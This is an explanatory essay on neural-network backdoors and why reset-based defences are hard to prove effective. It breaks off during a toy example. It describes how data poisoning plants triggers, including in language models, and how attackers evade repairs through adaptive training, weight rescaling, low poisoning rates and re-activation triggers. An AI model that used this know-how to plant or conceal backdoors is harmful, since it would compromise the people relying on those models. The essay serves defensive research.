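# Why it is hard to prove that resetting neurons removes a backdoor from a neural network

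## Backdoors, the defender's position and what a guarantee is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern or condition chosen by the attacker, and otherwise the model behaves as its user expects. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol appears on or near the face. The paper distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes, computed for one particular image, that make even an unaltered model misclassify it. These changes generally fail on other images, whereas a trigger works on nearly all of them, but only because the attacker has altered the model beforehand.

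Many defences try to repair a backdoored neural network by finding suspect neurons, resetting their weights and retraining briefly on clean data. These repairs often do well in tests, but researchers have seldom proved why they work, and part of the difficulty is deciding exactly what to prove.

### Networks, training and repair

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number, its weight for that output. It then adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper behind the best-known backdoor attack, write this for a whole layer as

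a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_i holds the activations of layer i, w_i its weights, b_i its constants, and φ is the non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights (a filter) slides across the picture. Work on resetting neurons usually counts one filter as one neuron.

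The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, usually by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program computes how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with a fresh batch of examples. As Gu and colleagues note, finding the best possible weights is NP-hard in general, so practitioners rely on heuristics. This already makes a proof difficult, because no formula gives the weights at which training stops.

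Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually briefly and on less data. Pruning switches neurons off, typically by fixing their weights or outputs at zero. A reset, which many researchers call reinitialisation, overwrites chosen weights with zeros or new random values but lets later training change them.

### How poisoning installs a backdoor

The running example is BadNets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 of them for training. Gu and colleagues worked with handwritten digits and traffic signs, but the CIFAR-10 version has since become a standard test. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker pastes a 3×3 white square into the bottom-right corner of 5,000 training images, or 10%, and changes their labels to class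 0, aeroplanes. The square covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in each image.

Ordinary training then installs the backdoor. In most of the altered images, the pictured object (a frog, a lorry) no longer predicts the label but the white square does, so weights that raise the aeroplane score in response to the square lower the loss. Ordinary recognition still lowers the loss on the other 45,000 images, so gradient descent produces a network that does both. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary pair of networks, one that classifies the image and one that only detects the trigger, plus a final step in which the second can override the first. A real attacker cannot add a second network, since the user usually fixes the architecture, but can use poisoned data to get both functions into a single set of weights.

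In their digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed only to recognise the trigger. Their traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. A backdoor neuron is one whose output changes strongly when the trigger is added to the input, and reset defences look for such neurons.

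They also tested how much those neurons mattered by retraining the final layers of a backdoored network for American signs on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. When they multiplied the input weights of the suspect neurons by twenty before retraining, these accuracies fell to 68.3% and 45.1%. Strengthening the neurons strengthened the backdoor, which is fair evidence that they carry it. The experiment is weaker evidence about how well backdoors survive retraining, because it did not retrain the convolutional layers that detect the trigger.

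A backdoored classifier's clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target label. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 91.32% and an ASR of 95.03%. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a clean accuracy of 93.65% for the same architecture after normal training. This gap of about two points would hardly alarm a user who has no backdoor-free copy for comparison, and in the original digit experiments the gap was at most 0.17 points. Testing on clean images cannot expose the backdoor, since none of them contains the trigger.

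### What the defender has

The defender receives the finished model and can read and change every weight. The defender also has a small set of clean images, which was 5% of the data in Lin and colleagues' experiments, or roughly 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the trigger, the target label or the poisoned images. A repair made under these conditions is called a post-training defence, or "backdoor repair" in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026). Two-stage reset defences, which overwrite suspect weights and then fine-tune the model, are post-training defences.

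Defenders often can't replace an infected model with a new one. Wang and colleagues describe users who have the infected model and some validation data but never had the training set, and others whose task requires a particular supplier's model. A few thousand images are also far too few to train a comparable classifier from scratch. The defender therefore has to keep most of what the network has learned.

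Anyone who downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it is in this position, since anyone can upload a backdoored model to a public repository. The same is true for language models. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a recent paper on backdoor removal, still requires the defender to have identified the trigger in advance and covers only a limited set of synthetic attacks.

### Measurement and explanation

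Most of the support for post-training defences comes from experiments in which researchers run a known attack, apply the defence and measure the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy again. Lin and colleagues' reset method, TSBD (Two-Stage Backdoor Defense), reduces the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 95.03% to 1.31%, while clean accuracy falls from 91.32% to 90.72%. Over eight attacks, the average ASR falls from 97.29% to 2.18%. These results are strong and don't depend on any theory, but they cover only eight attacks, and the same experiments show that success against one attack can be a poor predictor of success against another. In the Blended attack, the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image.

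| Defence | What it does | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.03% | 99.92% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on the clean images | 1.48% | 96.11% |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger and trains the model out of its response | 1.27% | 99.92% |
| NAD | Fine-tunes with a second network as teacher | 2.14% | 97.69% |
| i-BAU | Searches for harmful perturbations and trains against them | 1.21% | 50.53% |
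| TSBD | Resets suspect weights, then fine-tunes | 1.31% | 2.61% |

Someone who looked only at BadNets would judge all five defences about equally good.

Lin and colleagues use neuron activations to explain why their defence works. In their backdoored networks, neurons respond more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones. They argue that this makes the neurons responsible easy to spot, because their weights change a lot when one deliberately raises the model's loss on clean data. Unlike a table of test results, this explanation gives some reason to expect success on untested networks, so long as their backdoors work through strongly activated neurons. But it rests on patterns in a handful of trained networks and doesn't show that every backdoored network must have them. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and builds the backdoor to survive it, can try to make a network that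 doesn't. Wu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the field's history, in which a new attack or defence relies on some observation and a more advanced opponent soon breaks it.

### What a removal guarantee states

A removal guarantee is a theorem that bounds what a trigger can still do after the defence. To state one, fix a class A of attacks and a class T of triggers. Each attack in A produces a model, and the defence turns that model, together with the clean data, into a repaired model g. A trigger is a function π that takes an input x to its triggered version π(x). The guarantee then reads:

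For every attack in A and every trigger π in T, Pr( g(π(x)) ≠ g(x) ) ≤ η.

Here x is a random ordinary input and η is a small number, say 0.01. After the defence, no trigger in the class changes the prediction on more than a fraction η of inputs, whichever attack in A produced the model.

A bound of this kind also limits the ASR. If the repaired model assigns a triggered input to the target label t, either the trigger changed the prediction or the model would have answered t anyway, so

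Pr( g(π(x)) = t ) ≤ η + Pr( g(x) = t ).

With ten classes of equal size the last term is about 10%, which is what chance alone would give. (ASR figures as low as 1% are possible when the evaluator leaves out test images that really belong to the target class.)

Besides the inequality, a useful theorem must limit the loss of clean accuracy, because a network with all its weights at zero gives the same answer to every input and satisfies the inequality with η = 0. The theorem will usually have to allow a small probability of failure as well, because the clean data are a random sample and fine-tuning involves chance. If the attacker committed to a trigger before the repair, it is enough to prove that, for each trigger, the defence works with high probability. An attacker who can inspect the repaired model before choosing a trigger requires the stronger guarantee that, with high probability,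 the defence works for all triggers at once.

The theorem's value depends largely on T. T cannot contain every function, since a function that replaces each photograph with a picture of an aeroplane should change the prediction. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as a function that keeps the altered input within a small distance of the original and yields the target label with high probability. The distance limit is a natural way to bound T, but it still allows many functions. In the paper's experiments, the original triggers succeeded only 7–10% of the time after repair with NAD, roughly chance, but small perturbations optimised separately for each image still produced the target label in 63–85% of cases. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to a leftover backdoor, because clean networks also have adversarial examples and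 the main results include no matching search on them.

So a theorem about fixed patches would not cover those perturbations, while a theorem about all small changes would require robustness that ordinary clean networks lack. Stronger senses of removal require even more, and they need their own definitions.

Guarantees of this general type do exist. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves one for tasks in which the correct label is close to a linear function of the input and the inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region. The method leaves the weights unchanged, queries the supplied model at random points and combines the answers. If the supplied model is accurate enough on average, then however maliciously it was built, the result for every input lies within a fixed tolerance of a reference value that does not depend on that model, except with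 negligible probability. This is stricter than a bound on a fraction of inputs. The defender can check the accuracy condition with a modest number of random samples, but generally has to assume that the task meets its condition, and image recognition tasks such as telling frogs from lorries are not close to linear.

### What a benchmark table leaves open

A benchmark table covers only a few members of A and T and provides no information about the rest. In the BadNets experiment, the test images are a fair sample of ordinary inputs, so the measured ASR of 1.31% is probably right to within a few tenths of a point for that trigger and network. The same reasoning doesn't extend to other triggers. The experiment used one colouring of a 3×3 patch in one position, but such a patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions and, with 256 brightness levels in each of three colour channels, can be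 coloured in about 10^65 ways. The patch also wasn't drawn at random from the class, and a real attacker will look for the member that works best.

If neighbouring triggers behaved alike, one could represent many. Wu and colleagues checked this by training networks with the BadNets square in one position and testing them with it in another. On CIFAR-10, a square in the other corner of the same row tended to activate the backdoor, while squares in the opposite row did not. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this pattern did not appear.

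Published tests also use a narrow selection of attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, typically against one to five attacks. Only about 58% of the defences included any test or discussion of an adaptive attacker. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, and the results varied with the dataset, the architecture and the trigger. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, most of the defences they tried either left the ASR high or badly reduced the model's clean accuracy.

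## How reset defences work, step by step

A defender who resets neurons has to choose which weights to overwrite without seeing the trigger, then repair the network without training the backdoor back in. TSBD, the two-stage method of Lin and colleagues, is a convenient example because they describe every operation exactly and tested several of them separately. The first stage performs clean unlearning, scores each neuron and resets the chosen weights to zero. The second stage repairs the network by fine-tuning it. Each operation depends on an assumption that the paper supports with experiments but does not prove.

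### Clean unlearning

In clean unlearning, the defender makes a copy of the supplied model and trains the copy in reverse, so that the loss on the clean images rises:

max_θ E_((x,y)∈D) [ L(f(x; θ), y) ]

Here D is the set of clean images x with their correct labels y, θ is all the weights, f(x; θ) is the network's output, L is the loss and E is the average over D. The learning rate, or step size, is small (0.0001). The process stops when clean accuracy has fallen to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. This takes about 21 seconds on one graphics card. The ruined copy is used only to find which weights changed.

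A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't run poison unlearning, which here means raising the loss on triggered images until the attack fails. Clean unlearning serves as a stand-in, even though none of the clean images contains the trigger. To support this, Lin and colleagues ran both kinds of unlearning on networks backdoored by four attacks: BadNets; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; and SSBA and Input-aware, which make a different trigger for each image. The neurons whose weights moved far in one process also tended to move far in the other.

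They also looked at activations in the last convolutional layer for a reason. During poison unlearning, the neurons' response to triggered images fell. During clean unlearning it rose, while the response to clean images hardly changed in either case. Lin and colleagues infer that neurons which already respond strongly to the trigger are easy to push higher still, and that this drowns out ordinary recognition. They summarise the idea as

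NWC ∝ |Δh_c| + |Δh_p|

where NWC is the neuron weight change, and Δh_c and Δh_p are the changes in the neuron's average activation on clean and on triggered images. They offer this as a rough attribution and do not derive it. In general it can't hold exactly, since a neuron's weights can move a long way in directions that cancel out and leave its average activation where it was.

This step assumes that raising the clean loss changes the weights of backdoor neurons more than those of other neurons. The assumption can fail when a backdoor neuron outputs exactly zero on every clean image because its inputs add up to a negative number, which its non-linear function turns into zero. A slight change to the neuron's weights then leaves its output and the clean loss unchanged, so gradient steps don't move those weights unless changes in earlier layers switch the neuron on. Its NWC can therefore stay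 at zero however much the backdoor depends on it. The traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues contained some neurons like this. TSBD did remove BadNets on CIFAR-10, but so did fine-tuning alone, so that result doesn't show whether the assumption holds.

### Scoring the neurons

The defender next compares the ruined copy with the original. For neuron k, with weights numbered by i,

NWC(k) = Σ_i | θ_ul(k,i) − θ_bd(k,i) |

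where θ_bd(k,i) is a weight in the supplied model and θ_ul(k,i) is the same weight after unlearning. If a neuron has three weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and unlearning moves them to 0.7, −0.5 and 0.1, its NWC is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5.

Lin and colleagues compared the NWC ranking with a ranking by trigger-activated change (TAC), the measured difference in a neuron's activation with and without the trigger. At every cut-off they tried, the top neurons by NWC overlapped more with the top neurons by TAC than the top neurons by four other defences' scores did. This is useful evidence because NWC, unlike TAC, can be computed without the trigger.

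Even so, the size of a weight change is an imperfect measure of a neuron's role, because it depends on how the weights are scaled. If a neuron's non-linear function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling its incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. But this halves the gradient on the incoming weights, so the first unlearning step moves them half as far (the outgoing weights move further). An attacker who edits the finished model could use this to lower a backdoor neuron's ranking without affecting the backdoor. The scoring step therefore needs an assumption about the scale of the weights as well as about the backdoor.

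### The reset

TSBD takes the 15% of neurons with the highest NWC, pools their weights, and sets to zero the 70% of those weights that changed most. It edits the original backdoored model, not the unlearned copy. If all neurons had the same number of weights, the reset would set 10.5% of all weights to zero.

Pooling the weights preserves more clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared three versions on four attacks, resetting more neurons until the ASR first fell to 0.05% or less. Zeroing every weight of the selected neurons left a clean accuracy of 70–76%. Zeroing the top 70% of weights within each neuron left 64–79%, and zeroing the top 70% of the pooled weights left 81–83%. High-scoring neurons probably also help with ordinary recognition, so keeping the weights that hardly moved preserves some of that ability.

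These figures make the reset look more decisive than it would be for a defender. The experimenters knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate and stop when it reached zero. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate and must fix the two percentages in advance.

The reset removes the backdoor only if the remaining weights cannot carry it. When Lin and colleagues varied the share of selected neurons between 1% and 90%, the final ASR stayed low and the final clean accuracy stayed high over a wide range. This means the setting needs no careful tuning, but it also makes the method harder to explain, because a defence that worked by picking out the right neurons should be sensitive to how many it picks. Lin and colleagues suggest that the later fine-tuning evens out the differences. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons would have helped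 to separate the effect of neuron selection from that of fine-tuning, but their comparisons of reset schemes do not include this test.

### Repair fine-tuning

A clean accuracy of 82% is too low for use, so the defender trains the reset network on the clean images, with this loss:

L_ft(θ) = L_ce(θ) + λ ‖∇L_ce(θ)‖₂

L_ce is the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy). Its gradient, ∇L_ce, is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and ‖·‖₂ is the length of that list as a vector. The second term penalises steep slopes, which favours weights around which the loss is flat.

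Computing the gradient of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so TSBD uses an approximation:

∇L_ft(θ) ≈ (1 − α) ∇L_ce(θ) + α ∇L_ce( θ + r ∇L_ce(θ)/‖∇L_ce(θ)‖₂ ), with α = λ/r

At each update, the program computes the ordinary gradient, temporarily moves the weights a distance r uphill, computes the gradient again there, and updates the original weights with a mixture of the two. With the defaults r = 0.05 and α = 0.7, λ is 0.035 and the mixture is 30% the first gradient and 70% the second. Training lasts 20 passes through the clean images, or roughly 200 updates for 2,500 images in batches of 256.

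The penalty is based on experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which one pass of clean unlearning produced larger gradients at the neurons of backdoored networks than at those of a clean network. The highest average activation was also larger, at 1.71 compared with 0.57. They conclude that fine-tuning should keep gradients small. But even if clean networks have small gradients, a network with small gradients isn't necessarily clean.

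The paper reports the attack success rate (ASR) for the four attacks it examines most closely. The LF attack's trigger is a smooth, barely visible pattern.

| Attack | Fine-tuning without a reset | Reset only | Reset, then ordinary fine-tuning | Reset, then penalised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.48% | 0.00% | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 96.11% | 0.00% | 6.39% | 2.61% |
| LF | 78.44% | 0.00% | 5.57% | 2.64% |
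| SSBA | 74.79% | 0.00% | 7.6% | 1.66% |

Clean accuracy after either kind of repair was between 90.7% and 91.6%. For Blended, LF and SSBA, the drop from the first column to the third is the best evidence that the reset itself contributes to the defence, since both columns use ordinary fine-tuning. The rise from the second column to the third is just as important for a theory, because it shows that ordinary fine-tuning on clean images brought part of the attack back. Something in the reset network therefore still made the backdoor easier to relearn than chance would suggest, even when the ASR was zero. The penalty reduced this rebound but did not eliminate it.

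How much of the backdoor survives also depends on the size of the fine-tuning steps. Averaged over all eight attacks, Lin and colleagues found:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.43% | 6.69% | 0.57% |
| 0.01 (default) | 91.70% | 2.18% | 2.61% |
| 0.001 | 92.50% | 7.12% | 15.19% |
| 0.0001 | 91.83% | 15.37% | 29.33% |

When the network is trained on clean data with the smallest steps after the reset, clean accuracy recovers fully, but the Blended attack still succeeds almost a third of the time. Perhaps the default reset leaves some of the backdoor in place and larger steps destroy it, or perhaps small steps restore what the reset removed. Either way, the reset alone doesn't account for the final result. The assumption at this stage is that training on clean data, from this starting point and with this step size, ends at weights that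 ignore the trigger.

### How far the results extend

In the eight CIFAR-10 tests, where the average ASR fell to about 2%, average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.34% to 91.70%. Most of the rise comes from networks that the attack had damaged. SIG, which overlays faint stripes on images, left one network with 84.48% clean accuracy, and the repair raised it to 90.41%. The repair also worked on two other image collections. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average ASR fell from 99.19% to 1.01%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. On German traffic signs, the average ASR fell from 92.19% to 0.93%. Lin and colleagues report single figures without error bars, so small differences between methods mean little.

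Less clean data mostly costs accuracy. With 250 images instead of 2,500, the average ASR was still 2.93%, but clean accuracy dropped to 86.42%.

The method works less well when the attacker poisons only 1% of the training images instead of 5% or 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the lower rate makes the weight changes of backdoor neurons less conspicuous. If so, the correlation behind the method depends on how many images the attacker chooses to poison, and a careful attacker already has good reason to poison as few as possible.

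TSBD's results also varied with the network's architecture. On VGG19, an older convolutional design, the average ASR after TSBD was 5.06%, and the Input-aware attack still succeeded 13.29% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across the image. There, TSBD reduced the ASR of WaNet from 80.95% to 1.59% and lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy. Against Input-aware, it reduced the ASR from 92.30% to 4.43%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.65% to 86.11%. Two attacks are too few to tell which result is typical.

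### Pruning the quiet neurons, or the repurposed ones

Fine-pruning, one of the earliest post-training defences, looks for almost the opposite neurons. Lin and colleagues describe the defender running clean images through the network, switching off the least responsive neurons until clean accuracy drops noticeably, and then fine-tuning the rest. The pruned neurons stay off during fine-tuning, whereas TSBD lets the weights it has zeroed change again. Fine-pruning assumes that backdoor neurons stay inactive until the trigger appears, so it would catch the zero-output neuron that clean unlearning cannot change. But in the backdoored networks that Lin and colleagues examined, neurons with a high NWC tended to be more active on clean images too, so fine-pruning would miss them. Replacing fine-pruning's criterion with NWC lowered the ASR on most of the eight attacks.

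Results for fine-pruning also vary widely between research groups. Lin and colleagues tested it against BadNets on CIFAR-10 and measured an attack success rate of 57.13% afterwards. For the same attack and dataset, *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reports 15.11%, and *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) reports 1.14%. The group with the highest figure had the most clean data, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. Settings such as the number of pruned neurons are a more likely explanation. Anyone who wants to prove something about "fine-pruning" would first have to say which of these procedures they mean.

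Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the method of Li and colleagues, starts with clean unlearning, just as TSBD does, but uses it differently. The defender keeps the unlearned network, freezes its weights, and gives each filter a multiplier between 0 and 1, initially set to 1. Training on the same clean images then adjusts only the multipliers m:

min over m of E_((x,y)∈D) [ L(f(x; m ⊙ θ_ul), y) ]

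where m ⊙ θ_ul means that each filter's weights are scaled by its multiplier. Filters whose multipliers fall close to zero are the suspects, and the defender prunes them from the original model. No fine-tuning follows.

The method depends on unlearning being able to change individual weights while recovery can only scale whole filters up or down. If recovery could also change individual weights, it would undo the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues argue that the restriction forces the network to repurpose filters that carry the backdoor, and that these filters' multipliers shrink in the process. Their evidence is a set of activation maps from one network and a comparison of all four combinations of weight-level and filter-level phases, in which only weight-level unlearning followed by filter-level recovery removed the backdoor effectively.

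In Li and colleagues' experiments, RNP used 500 clean images and reduced the average ASR of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.34% to 5.03%. Pruning 41 neurons was enough against BadNets. They also built two adaptive attacks, one of which trains the backdoored network to imitate the activations of a clean one. After RNP, these attacks succeeded 13.22% and 18.09% of the time. In tests by Lin's group, however, RNP left an average ASR of 29.28% and had no effect on SIG, whose ASR had fallen to 0.43% in the original experiments. More clean data can even reduce accuracy. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the clean set grew to 5,000 images.

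Both methods start with clean unlearning, but the papers describe its effect in nearly contradictory terms. Li and colleagues hold that it erases clean neurons and largely preserves backdoor neurons, while Lin and colleagues hold that backdoor neurons change most. They could both be right if unlearning changes a backdoor neuron's weights a lot but leaves it responding to the trigger at least as strongly as before. The rising activations in Lin's experiments fit this reading. The two claims would still be different premises for a theorem, because RNP relies on the neuron's function surviving unlearning, while TSBD relies on its weights changing a lot.

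### Random resets

ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"), a method by Min and colleagues, searches only the network's last layer. For CIFAR-10, this layer has ten neurons, one per class, each with 512 weights and a constant. After clean unlearning, the defender adds up each neuron's weight changes and flags the outliers. In Min and colleagues' running example, a network with the Blended backdoor, neuron 0 (the attacker's target class) scored 23.20 and neuron 6 scored 12.43, both above the threshold of 3.5.

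Min and colleagues present the selection rule openly as a hypothesis and argue that raising the loss gives an incentive to alter backdoor weights. The last layer is simple enough to go further. For one image x with label y, a step of unlearning with learning rate η changes the weights of class k by

Δw_k = η ( p_k − [k = y] ) φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of 512 features that the earlier layers compute, p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and the bracket is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. According to Li and colleagues, an unlearned network tends to answer every clean image with the backdoor label. Once that happens p_0 is close to 1, so the weights of class 0 move on the nine-tenths of images that belong to other classes. The weights of any other class move appreciably only on its own tenth. If the features are similar in size, class 0 moves about nine times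 as far, which would explain why neuron 0 stood out. But the formula involves no trigger. If unlearning drove a clean network towards some favourite class, the neuron for that class would look just as suspicious.

The reset gives each flagged neuron fresh random weights, drawn evenly from between −0.0625 and 0.0625 for a neuron with 512 inputs, and sets its constant to zero. The defender then trains the whole network on the clean images with the loss

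L_ce(θ) + α Σ_(i∈S) ( w_i · w_i^old ) / ( ‖w_i‖ ‖w_i^old‖ )

where S is the set of flagged neurons, w_i the current weights of neuron i and w_i^old its weights in the supplied model. The added fraction is the cosine of the angle between old and new weights. It is lowest, at −1, when they point in opposite directions, so training pushes each flagged neuron away from its former self. (The formula would not work after a reset to zero, because a vector of length zero has no direction.)

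In the running example, the reset changed 1,026 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. The ASR was still 28.09% after three passes of training, and fell to 0.49% by the eighth, with a clean accuracy of 90.43%. So relearning contributed much of the effect, which makes sense because the earlier layers still detect the trigger after the reset and pass the signal to the last layer. ULRL works only if the old direction of the weights encodes the backdoor and turning away from it doesn't produce new weights that also respond to that signal.

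Min and colleagues report that, with 500 clean images, their defence cut the average attack success rate across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.18% to 1.23%. On VGG19 the average was 12.66%, and the SSBA attack still succeeded 36.93% of the time. They assume the attacker knows nothing about the defence, so their threat model excludes adaptive attackers.

### Language models

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to language models, where there is no fixed list of labels and the attacker usually wants the model to produce harmful or unwanted text. One method prunes and the other edits weights by projection, so neither is strictly a reset.

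*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DeCNIP. It first searches for words that act like a trigger, optimising candidates so that a harmful request containing them resembles a harmless one in the model's internal activations. It then locates the neurons tied to this effect and prunes them. On six open models, DeCNIP reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, so a rate of 60% would fall below 3%. It intervened in 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

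The method assumes that the words it finds work through the same neurons as the attacker's real trigger. This is plausible because, in some preliminary experiments, variants made by splitting up the original trigger in different ways also set off the backdoors. The same paper concludes that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but it also reports that, for one attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the trigger worked in 33 of 50 prompts when it came first and in only 9 when it came last.

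With NEEDLE, the method of *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, the defender starts from a known trigger and can therefore measure the backdoor's effect on the network directly. In each layer the defender averages the activations over responses to triggered prompts and over responses to ordinary ones. After a small correction and rescaling, the difference between the averages gives a direction b of length 1. The defender also estimates four directions that govern the model's refusals of harmful requests and collects them as the columns of a matrix R. The edit to an output matrix W is then

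W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖², with u = (I − RRᵀ) b

where I is the identity matrix and u is the part of b that does not overlap with the refusal directions. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖² and Rᵀu = 0, it follows that bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW. The edited matrix can no longer write anything along the backdoor direction, and what it writes along the refusal directions stays the same. A further update corrects for the drift that edits in earlier layers cause.

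This is a small theorem about the edited weights that holds for every input, and TSBD has no equivalent. It doesn't prove that the backdoor consists of that one direction, though the paper's experiments found that a single direction largely captures it. The theorem also doesn't cover what earlier layers have already written, because the edits begin at layer 12. In tests, NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR of the defences compared, including 0% on attacks that make the model insert malicious code.

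### What the researchers say about proof

The NeurIPS conference's author checklist includes a question on whether a paper gives full assumptions and proofs for each theoretical result. Lin and colleagues marked it as not applicable and explained: "All the results are empirically illustrated." Li and colleagues list the lack of a theoretical guarantee against unforeseen attacks as one of RNP's limitations.

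A fuller explanation comes from Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*. Their method learns two complementary pruning masks for the same network, one meant to delete the backdoor and keep ordinary recognition, the other meant to do the reverse, on the theory that components which pass both tests are more likely to be the right ones. In answer to the same checklist question they write that the non-convexity of the problem makes theoretical analysis "intractable", that they therefore refrain from strong theoretical claims, and that testing by experiment is standard practice in this literature. They do prove one lemma. If a′ and ā′ are the two mask values for a channel and s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the masks share it, then

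| a′ + ā′ − 1 | ≤ 2s

so the masks become exact opposites as s goes to zero. The lemma concerns the masks alone and would hold just as well in a network without a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues also acknowledge that their method brings no improvement against reactivation attacks, which try to wake whatever remains of a backdoor after the repair.

Non-convexity means that the loss can have many separate local minima over the possible weights or masks, so gradient descent may end in a poor one. This makes it hard to prove that a defence will find the right mask or the right neurons. It is a weaker reason for proving nothing at all, because a statement of the form "if the reset covers every neuron with a certain property, then the trigger can change the output by at most a given amount" doesn't depend on how anyone found the neurons. A defender could try to check its condition afterwards.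 Dunnett and colleagues note that some other defences, mostly ones that fine-tune, come with certain theoretical claims.

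## What it means for a backdoor to be removed

Researchers use "removed" for several different conditions, and proving one does not necessarily prove another. For example, TSBD's reset reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the Blended attack to zero, but ordinary fine-tuning then restored part of the attack. Whether the backdoor counted as removed could therefore depend on whether the ASR was measured before or after fine-tuning.

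### Four definitions

Let g be the repaired model, π the attacker's trigger, t the target label and x a random ordinary input from another class. Let c be a never-poisoned model with the same architecture and training recipe.

1. Trigger removal means that the original trigger no longer works: Pr( g(π(x)) = t ) ≤ η.
2. Neighbourhood removal means that no trigger close to the original works: Pr( g(π′(x)) = t ) ≤ η for every trigger π′ that differs from π by at most ρ in every pixel of every image.
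3. Internal removal means that the neurons no longer respond to the trigger: E| h_k(π(x)) − h_k(x) | ≤ ε for every neuron k, where h_k is its activation. In other words, no neuron has a trigger-activated change (TAC) above ε.
4. Relearning removal means that g relearns the backdoor no faster than c learns it: r(g; n, s) ≤ r(c; n, s) + ε for all n and s up to stated limits. Here r(m; n, s) is the ASR of model m after s training steps on data that include n triggered images labelled t.

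Neighbourhood removal includes trigger removal, because π lies in its own neighbourhood. Relearning removal also includes a version of trigger removal, because at zero training steps the inequality compares the two models' attack success rates.

A network that no longer responds to the original trigger may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can adjust the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports tests of FST, a defence that resets the last layer and fine-tunes the network, against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. FST cut the attack success rate to 0.20%, but a slightly altered trigger then succeeded 99.62% of the time.

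Neighbourhood removal has the opposite problem, because networks that never had a backdoor can fail it. The same kind of search succeeded 85.00% of the time against clean CIFAR-10 networks.

Clean networks can also fail the test for internal removal, since any network that detects edges will respond to a white square in the corner. One could allow as much response as the clean network c shows, but the neurons of two separately trained networks don't correspond one to one. Rescaling the weights can change an activation without changing any prediction.

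A test for relearning removal can distinguish g from c only when n and s are small. Every network learns BadNets from 5,000 poisoned images, and with enough triggered data, g and c will both end near 100%.

### A repair that passes three tests and fails the fourth

A toy example shows that trigger, neighbourhood and internal removal together do not imply relearning removal. Suppose a network computes the score of the target class as

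score of t = ordinary score + v · u · z

where the input z is 1 if the white square is present and 0 if it is not. A hidden neuron multiplies z by its incoming weight u, and the target class multiplies the result by v. (The neuron has no non-linear function, to keep the arithmetic simple.) In the attacker's network u = v = 5, so the trigger adds 25 to the score.

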